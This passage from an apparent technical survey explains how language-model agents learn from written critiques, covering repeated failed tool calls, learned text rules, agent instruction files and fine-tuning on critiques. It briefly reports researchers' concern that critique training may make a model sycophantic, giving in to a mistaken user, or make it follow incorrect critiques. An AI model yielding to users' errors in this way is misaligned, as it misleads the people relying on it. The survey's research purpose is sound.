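Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on such conversations about mathematics, with a reward of 1 if it eventually reached the right answer. Afterwards it also made better use of critiques in other subjects. Its accuracy with a teacher rose from 42% to 56% on a set of linguistic puzzles and from 33.3% to 37.0% on programming problems. Reinforcement learning on single answers to mathematics problems had almost no effect on either score. Using a critique therefore appears to be a trainable skill, separate from solving the problem. The researchers worry that this training might also encourage sycophancy, where a model gives in to a mistaken user.

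Critiques of more ordinary flaws are easier to act on. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model revised responses with known problems. On natural examples, it fixed 89% of the problems with written feedback and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without it.

### How the record of a failure can make a repeat more likely

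The models in these experiments may have repeated their drafts and answers because language models tend to reproduce text already in their context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on GPQA questions with wrong answers already in the conversation. When a model then chose wrongly, it repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time. The researchers had picked the wrong answers at random from the available options, so the models were not just returning to mistakes they would have made anyway.

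The text an agent revises is usually a tool call. The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, normally adds each failed call and its error message to the context and asks the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured whether this makes the model less likely to repeat the same call.

Suppose that the airline's booking tool had rejected the change in step 4. Let C be the context before the call, *a* the exact text of the call, and *o* the error message. Gumaan defines the corrective gain of the record as

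G = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C, a, o)

The first term is the log-probability that the model writes the call before trying it, and the second is the log-probability that the model writes the same call again after seeing it fail. If the error message works as intended, the second term is lower and G is positive.

Gumaan tested six small models in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Each failed call was a correct call with one deliberate error, such as "find_contacts" for "find_contact", so the measurement did not depend on each model's own mistakes. G was negative for all six models and averaged −17.38 nats (natural-logarithm units). On average, each token in the call became about 2.8 times as likely after the failure as before it.

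Two other measures are easier to interpret. Gumaan compared the probabilities of four possible next calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the total rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from 0%. That 19% rate ranged from 43% for the smallest model to 0% for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

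The record does two things at once. It puts the text of the call into the context, and it reports that the call failed. To separate them, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded." If *n* is this neutral message, the two effects are

copying term = log p(a | C, a, n) − log p(a | C)

meaning term = log p(a | C, a, o) − log p(a | C, a, n)

and they add up to −G. For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the copying term was 11.67 and the meaning term 2.24, which gives 13.91. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the total.

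If an error message discouraged the model from repeating its attempt, the meaning term would be strongly negative. In the simulated office, the term was slightly positive, perhaps because the message mentions the tool and the argument again. In a second setting, where models repaired Python programs and saw real error output, it was slightly negative, so the models did make some use of the message, but the effect of copying was many times larger.

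Neither shortening the error message nor adding a corrective hint to it measurably changed the probability of repeating the failed call. Quoting the failed call in the message raised the call's log-probability by another 0.71 nats, and a second failure of the same call raised it by 3.33 nats.

The correct call became more likely by 4.30 nats, but the failed call gained so much more that the balance between them shifted 13.12 nats towards the mistake. This addresses the objection that copying makes all similar text more likely, including the correct call, which often differs from the failed one by a single word.

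### Four ways to handle the failed call

Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 office tasks by itself, with up to six steps per task. The versions differed only in how the harness handled a failed call.

| Treatment of the failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
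| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Describe the failure without quoting the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keep both but block the call's text at decoding | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Delete the attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The harness replaces the failed call with a note giving the tool's name and the type of error, such as an unrecognised argument name. In the probability measurements, this removed 76% of the harmful effect. Noting only that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit comes from removing the call's text. Repeats fell from 31% to 16%, but with only 24 tasks, this could be chance.

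During decoding, the harness stops the model from completing any call that has already failed. Exact repeats fell to 8%, but the model did not always reconsider its approach. In one task, it had written the same faulty file-saving call five times in a row. With the block in place, it kept that call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

Adding the instruction "do not repeat" left the probability of a repeat almost unchanged, and the small drop in actual repeats is within the noise. However, the model solved 14 tasks with the instruction, compared with 10 without it. Gumaan reports this gain but does not claim to know the cause.

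Deleting the attempt caused by far the most repetition. It restores the exact context that led to the mistake, so a model that always picks the most probable token makes the same mistake again. With random sampling, a fresh start can produce a different attempt. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), code models of up to 7 billion parameters did better when asked afresh than when shown their failed program. When they saw the program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they started over. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), no type of feedback beat a fresh start for code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters given the same number of attempts.

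None of the treatments that remove or block the call's text increased the number of tasks solved. In 18% of its actions, this model wrote a sentence instead of the tool call the harness required, and rearranging the context does not fix that.

### Whether larger models behave the same way

Gumaan's models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the models behind most commercial agents. Within each family, the effect was weaker in the larger model. A line fitted through the six results reaches zero corrective gain at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves this point to between 20 and 79 billion, depending on which model is left out. Gumaan advises against treating it as a prediction. Larger models would need to be tested separately, which takes only a few hundred forward passes per model.

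Evidence on larger models is mixed and uses other measures. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) counted tasks in which an agent made the same tool call twice with identical arguments. In the default setup, where the tools tolerated imprecise inputs, Gemini-3-Flash did this in up to 45.5% of tasks and GPT-5-mini in up to 39.5% when they chose one step at a time. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B stayed below 3%. On the question set where Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini repeated calls most, their rates fell to about 6% when they planned all the steps in advance and replanned the remaining ones after a failure. When the search tool used only its top result, Gemini-3-Flash repeated calls more often, in 66.9% of tasks step by step and 13.9% with a full plan. These counts show that some large models get stuck, but they don't show that copying is the reason.

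*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that earlier errors in a model's context lead to further errors, and that showing the model less of its history helps. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect of earlier errors did not depend on model size but disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. In the exact-feedback tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had all their failed drafts in context and corrected nearly every one.

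### How a critique should refer to the failed action

A critique can give the location, fault and remedy of an error without repeating the text of the agent's call. For example, a reviewer could tell the airline agent, "In step 4 you changed the flight before checking the fare. Look up the fare rule first, and refuse if it forbids changes," instead of pasting in the booking call and adding "do not do this again." Gumaan's results support this approach for small models. Its benefit for large models is unmeasured, but it is a sensible precaution that has no downside.

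The original call normally stays in the agent's context, however the critique is worded. In the small models, this first copy did far more harm than a second copy inside the error message. A developer who wants to prevent repeats therefore has more to gain from replacing the call in the record with a description than from rewording the critique.

A description can also leave out something the agent needs. If the agent had booked the wrong date, "an argument was incorrect" would not identify which argument. Gumaan expects descriptions to work least well when the mistake is in a specific value. The critic can often avoid the problem by stating the right value, as in "the customer asked for Saturday", without quoting the wrong one.

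## Keeping critiques as written rules for later tasks

Revising an attempt helps only with the current task. When the run ends, the critique usually disappears with the rest of the context, and the airline agent will make the same mistake with the next customer who has a basic economy ticket. To carry the lesson over, a developer can turn the critique into a written rule and add it to the agent's instructions. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it works even for models the developer cannot train. People can also read, edit or delete the rule later.

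The process has four steps: diagnose a failed run, write a rule, select the rules worth keeping, and insert them into the context of later runs. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, write one update as

τ ~ π(· | x)

g = D(τ, R(τ))

x′ = U(x, g)

The text policy x is the agent's current written instructions. The agent π, with its weights frozen, follows x and produces the trajectory τ. The diagnosis D turns τ and its reward R(τ) into written feedback g, and the update U uses g to write a new policy x′. In the airline case, x could be the airline's policy document, g the critique "you did not check whether the fare allows changes", and x′ the same document with an added rule. Selection then determines whether x′ replaces x, normally by testing both on tasks that were not used to write the rule.

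### The four parts of a usable rule

A critique can refer to "step 4" because its reader has the run in view. A rule has to work in runs that its author never saw. Ray and Goyal list four things that it needs: a trigger, an action, a scope and an exception. Suppose that the airline agent uses one tool for both flight changes and cabin upgrades. A full rule might then be:

"Before you call the tool that changes a booking, look up the fare rule, and refuse if it forbids the change. Do this for every fare class. If the customer only wants a cabin upgrade on the same flights, go ahead, because every fare allows it."

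| Part | Wording in the rule | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Before you call the tool that changes a booking" | The agent checks the fare too late, after it has moved the ticket. |
| Action | "look up the fare rule, and refuse if it forbids the change" | The agent "takes care" with fares but never does the lookup. |
| Scope | "for every fare class" | The agent checks only basic economy tickets, and gives a customer with a standard ticket a forbidden change of destination. |
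| Exception | "If the customer only wants a cabin upgrade..." | The agent refuses upgrades to basic economy customers. |

The failed run supplies the rule's trigger and action, but the rule's scope and exception have to come from the policy document or other runs.

### From notes for a retry to optimised prompts

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent used stored text only when retrying the same task. After each failure, a model wrote a short reflection on what went wrong, and the agent kept the last one to three reflections in its context for the next attempt. In ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 further trials, whereas an agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the method solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4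 alone.

A smaller experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems separated the effect of the reflections from that of the tests the model wrote for its own programs. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems with neither, 60% with tests alone, 52% with reflections alone and 68% with both. Reflections helped only when the tests first established whether the program had failed. The gain was four problems, which is weak evidence. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the reflections were unhelpful and the agent did not improve.

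Many reflections would not help on other tasks. After failing to examine a mug under a lamp, one agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1, which is true only in that room. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks for lessons meant to hold across tasks. The system collects successful and failed attempts, then shows a model either a failure and a success on the same task or a group of successes on different tasks. The model maintains a list of rules using the operations ADD, EDIT, UPVOTE and DOWNVOTE. Each new rule starts with a count of two, later operations raise or lower the count, and the system deletes any rule whose count reaches zero.

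On new tasks, the agent receives the whole list, along with records of successful runs on similar tasks. Success rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and from 40% to 59% in ALFWorld. With the rules alone, the success rates were 36% and 50%. On HotpotQA, GPT-4's rules also worked better than rules the researchers wrote after studying the agent's mistakes, which gave 32%. When GPT-4 also saw the agent's reflections while writing the rules, success was only 29%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that false statements in the reflections misled GPT-4.

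*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) optimises prompts by analogy with the training of neural networks. In the simplest case, a model answers a prompt and the answer is evaluated. One model call then criticises the answer based on the evaluation, a second uses this criticism to explain how the prompt should change, and a third rewrites the prompt. The paper calls the written feedback a "gradient", although the method computes no derivatives.

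GPT-4o wrote feedback for GPT-3.5 over 12 rounds of three examples each, and the system kept a new prompt only if it did better on a validation set. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on a test of counting objects and from 72.9% to 81.1% on school mathematics. The improved counting prompt includes instructions to list each item with its quantity and then add up the quantities. The model gives a single answer in these tests, so GPT-4o doesn't have to search a long trajectory for the mistake.

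Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, changed how the search selects prompts. The system maintains a pool of candidates. In each round it:

1. picks a candidate and runs it on a few training tasks;
2. shows a model the trajectories, the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler error;
3. has the model rewrite the prompt of one module;
4. adds the new version to the pool if it scores better on the same few tasks, and then scores it on every validation task.

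GEPA picks a candidate prompt for the next round from those with the top score on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on many. A prompt that solves an unusual case can thus survive long enough for the system to build on it. With Qwen3 8B on four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the candidate with the best average.

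*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) compares each new version with the best so far. An evaluator states which is better and why, and the model that writes the next version sees all the earlier explanations. Overall, the method's results were close to GEPA's. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it led by 6 points on HoVer, a fact-checking test, and trailed by almost 9 on PUPA, a privacy test.

Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the feedback while designing molecules to bind to six proteins. The average score was 9.91 with written explanations, 8.17 with only the verdict on which molecule was better, and 8.13 with no feedback. Explanations shuffled between molecules gave 7.81, so the content mattered, not just the presence of text. However, the explanations included chemical properties and comparisons with known compounds, which a verdict alone lacks. The search also improved one molecule at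 a time, which is closer to revising an attempt than to writing a rule for later tasks.

### A test of learned rules against human-written ones

Most of these studies report whether the whole process raised the score. Ray and Goyal tried to find out where it breaks. They ask four questions:

- **Execution:** can the agent follow a useful rule?
- **Evidence:** does the trajectory show which decision mattered?
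- **Update:** can a model turn that evidence into a reusable rule?
- **Selection:** can validation keep the helpful rules and reject the harmful ones?

If the answer to any of them is no, the agent does not improve.

The agents were two frozen models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The main results come from eight kinds of text games in TextWorldExpress, including collecting coins, reading a map, sorting objects and doing arithmetic.

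To test execution, people wrote one rule of 15 to 38 words for each kind of game and labelled which kind each rule was for. With these rules, success rose from 25 to 33 of 160 games (15.63% to 20.63%), and the agents took 2.64 fewer turns on average. Both models improved. Small agents can therefore benefit from written rules, although success did not change in three of the eight kinds of game.

The models then had to write the rules themselves. In one experiment, they saw either a short summary of each training game or a trace with every action, observation and reward. In another, the researchers returned to a state in a failed game and tried two actions from there. If one led to a better outcome, the model could write a rule from a clean comparison. The control group used the same number of extra runs for full retries. Finally, the researchers ran GEPA. "Fixed prompt" in the table means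 the original instructions with no added rules.

| Comparison | Change in success (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written rules vs fixed prompt | +5.00 | 1.88 to 9.38 |
| Rules from traces vs rules from summaries | +3.75 | 0.00 to 8.12 |
| Rules from traces vs fixed prompt | −1.88 | −5.62 to 1.88 |
| Rules from same-state branches vs rules from retries | +0.31 | 0.00 to 0.94 |
| Rules from same-state branches vs fixed prompt | −1.25 | −3.75 to 0.00 |
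| GEPA vs fixed prompt | +1.25 | −3.13 to 5.63 |

Better evidence produced somewhat better rules, but no learned policy reliably beat the fixed prompt. Success was 11.25% with the rules from summaries and 16.88% without any rules, so those rules seem to have hurt performance. GEPA lowered Qwen's success by 1.25 points and raised Mistral's by 3.75.

The researchers then read the 32 rules that the models had written from summaries and traces.

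| Type of rule | From summaries | From traces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded strategy that the agent can carry out | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Plausible but too generic | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Shortcut that depends on a detail of one game | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong about the goal or about cause and effect | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Malformed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Many of the bad rules lacked one of the four parts or got it wrong. Mistral's coin rule had a bad trigger, because it called for taking the coin whenever the south door was open, even when no coin was in sight. Its map rule had no trigger and was just a list of moves. Using the full traces corrected some mistakes about cause and effect but added only one grounded rule. One person classified the rules and knew which evidence each came from, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

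Selecting rules by validation also failed. Validation accepted three of the seven valid rules from the same-state comparisons, including a coin rule that cut success from 5 to 1 of 20 games. It rejected an arithmetic rule that raised success from 1 to 2 of 20, although a one-game difference could easily be luck. The validation set had eight games of each kind, so a single game changed the score by 12.5 points. Stricter selection is not an obvious solution, because it also rejects good rules. In a separate check on saved results from simpler, partly scripted agents, raising the required improvement reduced the accepted rules from all 10 to 6, and test success fell from 56.7% to 46.2%.

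The study shows that these two models could use better rules than they could write. It does not show that learned rules fail in general, because it covers small models in text games, the intervals are wide, and the people who wrote rules had the advantage of knowing each kind of game. Ray and Goyal did not test ExpeL or Reflexion.

### Why GEPA did better elsewhere

Agrawal and colleagues had much better results with the same search method.

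| | Agrawal and colleagues | Ray and Goyal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | six benchmarks, optimised separately | eight kinds of text game, with one shared policy |
| Model | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B |
| Runs used in the search | 1,839 to 7,051 per benchmark | about 320 per model |
| Average score | 45.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 20.0 |

GEPA also beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, on average. GRPO averaged 48.9 after 24,000 runs per benchmark, though it scored higher than GEPA on the mathematics competition AIME, 38% to 32%. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2.

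Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since Qwen3 8B is barely larger than the other two, though it is newer. The budget probably matters more. Agrawal and colleagues used most of their runs to validate candidate rules, and needed only 79 to 737 training runs to find their best prompts. In the text games, GEPA had 24 training games and 32 validation games across all eight kinds, an average of three and four per kind.

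The tasks also differ in how easy it is to find the mistake. On IFBench, the evaluator can state which instruction the response broke, and in a question-answering system it can comment after each search. A text game returns observations and rewards, and the model has to work out which of many moves was the mistake.

GEPA also had more room to improve some prompts. The initial prompt for the second search on HotpotQA only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary. The optimised version explains that the query should find documents that the first search missed. Some of the gain may come from this better description of the task rather than from lessons about particular failures.

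ExpeL shows that learned rules can work in a text game, but GPT-4 wrote those rules for a GPT-3.5 agent. On HotpotQA, the success rate was 32% with rules written by GPT-3.5 and 39% with rules written by GPT-4. Having a stronger model write the rules therefore helps, at least when the evaluator gives little explanation.

Liu and colleagues report the strongest of these results on shared tests. Their NLPG system sends each rule to the module responsible for the fault and inserts only the highest-ranked rules for that module, whereas ExpeL inserts the whole list. On HotpotQA, IFBench and HoVer, NLPG averaged 59.0 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 51.1 for GEPA, and 63.3 with GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 59.4 for the best version of GEPA. These tasks also have evaluators that can identify specific faults, so it is unclear from these results whether the method would help in Ray and Goyal's games.

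Even in the favourable settings, a search can select a prompt that lowers performance. Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench fell from 36.9 to 30.4 when Agrawal and colleagues always revised the best candidate, and to 28.2 when they used a variant of GEPA that merges candidates.

### Corrections in a coding agent's instruction file

Software developers often write such rules by hand. Many projects contain a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent receives at the start of every task. If the agent keeps using the wrong command to run the tests, a developer can add a line with the right one.

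Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured the effect of whole files. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and ran four combinations of agent and model with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which could be chance (p = 0.21). The generated files lowered it by 2 points, which could also be chance. The developers' files increased costs by up to 19%, and the generated ones by 23% on average.

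The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. The files led the agents to run more tests and read more code, but not to solve more tasks. Project overviews, which many of the files contain, did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of a single correction. The files had 641 words on average, and only some of that text would have come from earlier mistakes. Success also meant passing tests of the program's behaviour, so an agent could follow a rule about a project's conventions perfectly without changing its score. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only specific requirements that the project's other documents do not cover. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a short, project-specific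 command may prevent enough failed attempts to justify including it, and advises developers to check this on representative tasks before making the command permanent.

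## Fine-tuning on critiques and corrected outputs

A written rule works only while it is in the agent's context, where it adds to the cost of running every task. A developer with access to the model's weights can instead fine-tune the model on critiques of its failures, so that the airline agent checks the fare without a reminder, but nobody can read, edit or delete the lesson afterwards.

A fine-tuning example has a context and a target, and training makes the model more likely to produce the target given the context. Once a critic has found the mistake in step 4 of the airline run and supplied a better action, the developer can choose among three targets.

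| Target | Context | Text the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Revised output | the conversation up to the customer's choice of the morning flight | a call that looks up the fare rule |
| Critique | the same conversation, the booking call, and a note that this call was a mistake | "I changed the flight without checking whether the fare allows it." |
| Both | the same as for the critique | the critique, then the call that looks up the fare rule |

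The agent works without a critic after training, so a critique is useful only if learning from it changes how the agent acts. The lookup call in the corrected output shows the agent what to do but not why, so the agent has to infer from many examples when a lookup is necessary. The critique explains why the lookup was needed but doesn't show the agent doing it, so a model might learn to explain the mistake and still make it.

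A model can also be trained to produce the revised output with the critique in its context. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025), a student model answers a question, and a teacher model critiques the answer and writes a better one. The student sees the critique during training but gets only the question afterwards. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with critiques in their context may also learn to follow incorrect critiques.

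### Training on the revision alone

Early work, such as the small Reddit summary experiment described above, mostly used the critique to produce a better output and then discarded it. The larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, calls this imitation learning from language feedback. The researchers collected comments on 5,000 summaries. For each summary, a model wrote five revisions and, unlike in the earlier experiment, also judged which one followed the comment best. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on that revision.

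Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after fine-tuning on human-written summaries and 27.3% after fine-tuning on the uncorrected ones (each ±1.7 points). The gain over fine-tuning on the uncorrected summaries was therefore real but small.

The comments did more to help the model fix the problems they described than to improve the summaries as a whole. Judges preferred the revised summary to the original 59.4% of the time when the model hadn't seen the comment and 63.9% when it had. The model fixed the problem described in the comment 30.8% of the time without seeing it and 49.6% with it, and picking the best of five revisions raised the latter to 57.4%. In a separate test, however, the model's choice of revision beat a random choice only 56% of the time, while the longest revision did so 65% of the time.

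Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, applied the method to short Python problems that a 6.1-billion-parameter code model had failed on every attempt. People described the bugs, and a second copy of the model rewrote the programs. This copy had been fine-tuned on 44 examples of human feedback and repairs. Only rewrites that passed the tests became training data, which left 78 examples. The table shows how often a single program from the model fine-tuned on those 78 examples passed all the tests on 100 new problems.

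| Fine-tuning data | Programs that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Reference solutions | 22% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| Model's repairs, based on human feedback | 36% |
| Feedback and repairs both by InstructGPT | 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt |

Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the reference solutions did badly because they look less like the programs the model itself writes. A repair changes the model's own program as little as possible, so it may be easier to learn from. InstructGPT's feedback was often irrelevant or wrong, but InstructGPT also wrote the repairs, so it's unclear whether the feedback or the repairs caused its poor result.

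Human critics are expensive, so researchers at Anthropic looked for a way to do without them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model respond to a request meant to provoke harmful content, critique its response against a written principle, and rewrite it. The model repeated the critique and rewrite four times per request, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful responses to keep it useful.

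Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by asking the model for a revision without one. They scored the harmlessness of both kinds of revision with a preference model, which is trained on human judgements. Critiques improved the scores for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. In samples from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the researchers found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. They kept the critique step in their main experiments, partly because critiques may make the model's reasoning more transparent. The test is indirect evidence about the effect on training, because it compared the revisions themselves, not models trained on them.

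Training on the revision alone gives some protection against bad critiques, because a false statement in the critique never becomes a training target. But the model never learns the critique's explanation, even when it is correct.

### Training on the critique alone

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, did the reverse and made the critique the whole target. Given a question x, someone else's answer y and a critique c of that answer, they trained a model to maximise

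log P(c | x, y)

The 50,000 questions came mostly from mathematics and science websites, and GPT-4o wrote the critiques. In tests, the model answered questions without writing critiques. The fairest comparison is with training on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions, since GPT-4o wrote both sets of targets. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After GPT-4o's answers | After GPT-4o's critiques |
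|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 36.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Critiques are usually longer than solutions, but the extra text explains at most a small part of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.2% when trained on critiques about as long as ordinary solutions. Training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%. Adding 50,000 good solutions from another source lowered the score to 54.8%, or to 51.6% when the model trained on them after the critiques.

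These results don't show that the gains came from naming faults. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so many of the critiques confirm an answer and name no fault. The critiques also verify steps and suggest improvements, so a critique of a wrong answer can contain much of the right one. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of the critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%, such as overlooking an error or faulting a correct step.

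*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* argues that training on critiques causes "format drift", because the model practises writing critiques when its users want answers. The general conversation scores reported by Wang and colleagues show little sign of this. On MT-Bench, which rates responses out of 10, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.49 after training on critiques and 5.38 after training on GPT-4o's answers.

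### Training an agent on critiques of its own steps

An early attempt to train on both critiques and revisions did worse than training on revisions alone. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* describes a version of GPT-3 trained to write a critique and then a revision. Its summaries beat human-written ones 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model trained only on revisions in the same evaluation. But the first model also had to write a critique before each revision during testing, and a bad critique could make the summary worse.

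Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, avoid this by using critiques only during training. Their method is called CAFT, for Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning, and it works as follows:

1. The student, which is the agent to be trained, attempts each training task 16 times.
2. An expert model reviews each turn. If the turn is wrong, the expert writes a one-sentence critique and the exact action to take instead.
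3. Each turn becomes a separate training example. For a correct turn, the target is what the student did.
4. For a wrong turn, the mistake stays in the context, followed by a fixed message that flags it and asks for an explanation and a better action. The target is the critique followed by the corrected action.

Training then minimises

L = −Σ w(q, y) · Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | q, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where q is the context, y is the target and yⱼ is its j-th token. The weight w is 1 for wrong turns and 0.1 for correct ones. In the airline run, step 4 would therefore count fully, with the critique and the fare lookup as its target. The reservation lookup in step 1 would count a tenth as much per token.

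The expert writes in the first person ("I skipped the required verification...") so that the student can produce the text as its own. In customer service, the expert is told to pass a step when in doubt and to mark which steps the official result depends on. The researchers discarded unmarked steps because the expert found fault too readily without this label. A long but harmless closing message, like the one in step 5, would not become a training example.

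The correct turns also mattered. When Zeng and colleagues left them out, success on customer-service tasks fell from 60.3% to 53.2% for the one student they tested this way. They suggest that a model trained only on its mistakes gets worse at the ordinary turns that make up most of a run. Raising their weight from 0.1 to 0.5 also lowered success, by 5.6 points for this student and 7.2 for another, probably because the training then mostly repeated what the students already did.

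### Results with and without the critique

The researchers tested four students on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench and on WebShop, the simulated online shop, always with Gemma 4 31B as the expert. To isolate the effect of the critique, they kept the runs and the expert's annotations the same and changed only how the student trained on wrong turns. One version removes the mistake from the context and trains on the corrected action, as in the first row of the airline table. Another keeps the mistake and the flag but trains only on the corrected action. The table shows the percentage of new tasks each student completed.

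| Student | Test | Before | Correction, mistake removed | Correction, mistake kept | Critique only | Critique and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | τ²-Bench | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | WebShop | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | τ²-Bench | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | WebShop | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
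| Gemma 4 31B | τ²-Bench | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | WebShop | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | τ²-Bench | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | WebShop | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

Training on both the critique and the correction beat training on the correction alone, with the mistake removed, by 8.4 points on average. Without one result, Nemotron on WebShop, the average falls to 5.6 points.

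Training on the critique alone beat training on the correction alone, with the mistake kept in the context, by an average of 5.0 points. Excluding Nemotron's WebShop result, the gap was 3.1 points. Students trained only on critiques chose right actions more often, even though they never trained on the right action for a wrong turn. Training on the correction as well as the critique added about 2 points. Keeping the mistake in the context made little difference by itself, except for Nemotron.

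Some of these differences are small. The customer-service test has 60 tasks, so an agent that consistently solves one more gains 1.7 points. However, critiques beat corrections in all eight comparisons, which would be unlikely if critiques had no effect.

Zeng and colleagues also let the expert watch three of the students during test runs and replace any action it judged wrong. After training on critiques and corrections, the students needed fewer replacements. For example, replacements per run fell from 4.19 to 3.20 for Gemma 4 E2B in customer service and from 5.99 to 2.66 for Nemotron on WebShop. The students had evidently learned to avoid many of the mistakes the expert recognises. On WebShop, though, the success rate with the expert's help fell from 80–81% to 68–75%. The researchers suspect that the errors the expert misses had become more damaging.

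### What the expert needs to see

In these experiments the expert had privileged information. For customer service, it saw the reference actions, the scoring criteria and the customer's hidden instructions. It also had detailed guidance on what counts as a mistake. The researchers removed each kind of help in turn, had the expert annotate the same runs again, and retrained three students on the new annotations.

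| What the expert had | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged information and detailed guidance | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |
| Privileged information only | 40.1 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| Detailed guidance only | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 |
| Neither | 32.9 | 43.3 | 57.2 |

Removing the privileged information lowered scores by 7.5 points on average when the expert kept its detailed guidance. For the two small Gemma models, this nearly cancelled or even reversed the benefit of critiques. They did worse than when trained only on corrected actions from an expert with full information (35.9% and 49.7%). The expert still had the airline's policy, so it could have noticed that a basic economy ticket allows no changes, but it lacked certainty about the right outcome. The experiment doesn't show how much removing the information affected the critiques in particular, because the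 expert's choice of which steps to flag and its corrected actions also changed.

An expert that knows the answer can also write critiques that are useless to the student. For example, the critique "The reference solution refuses this request" is true but doesn't help the airline agent, which will never see a reference solution. For WebShop, the expert's instructions therefore forbid mentioning the target product and require reasons that the agent could find on its screen, such as a missing size.

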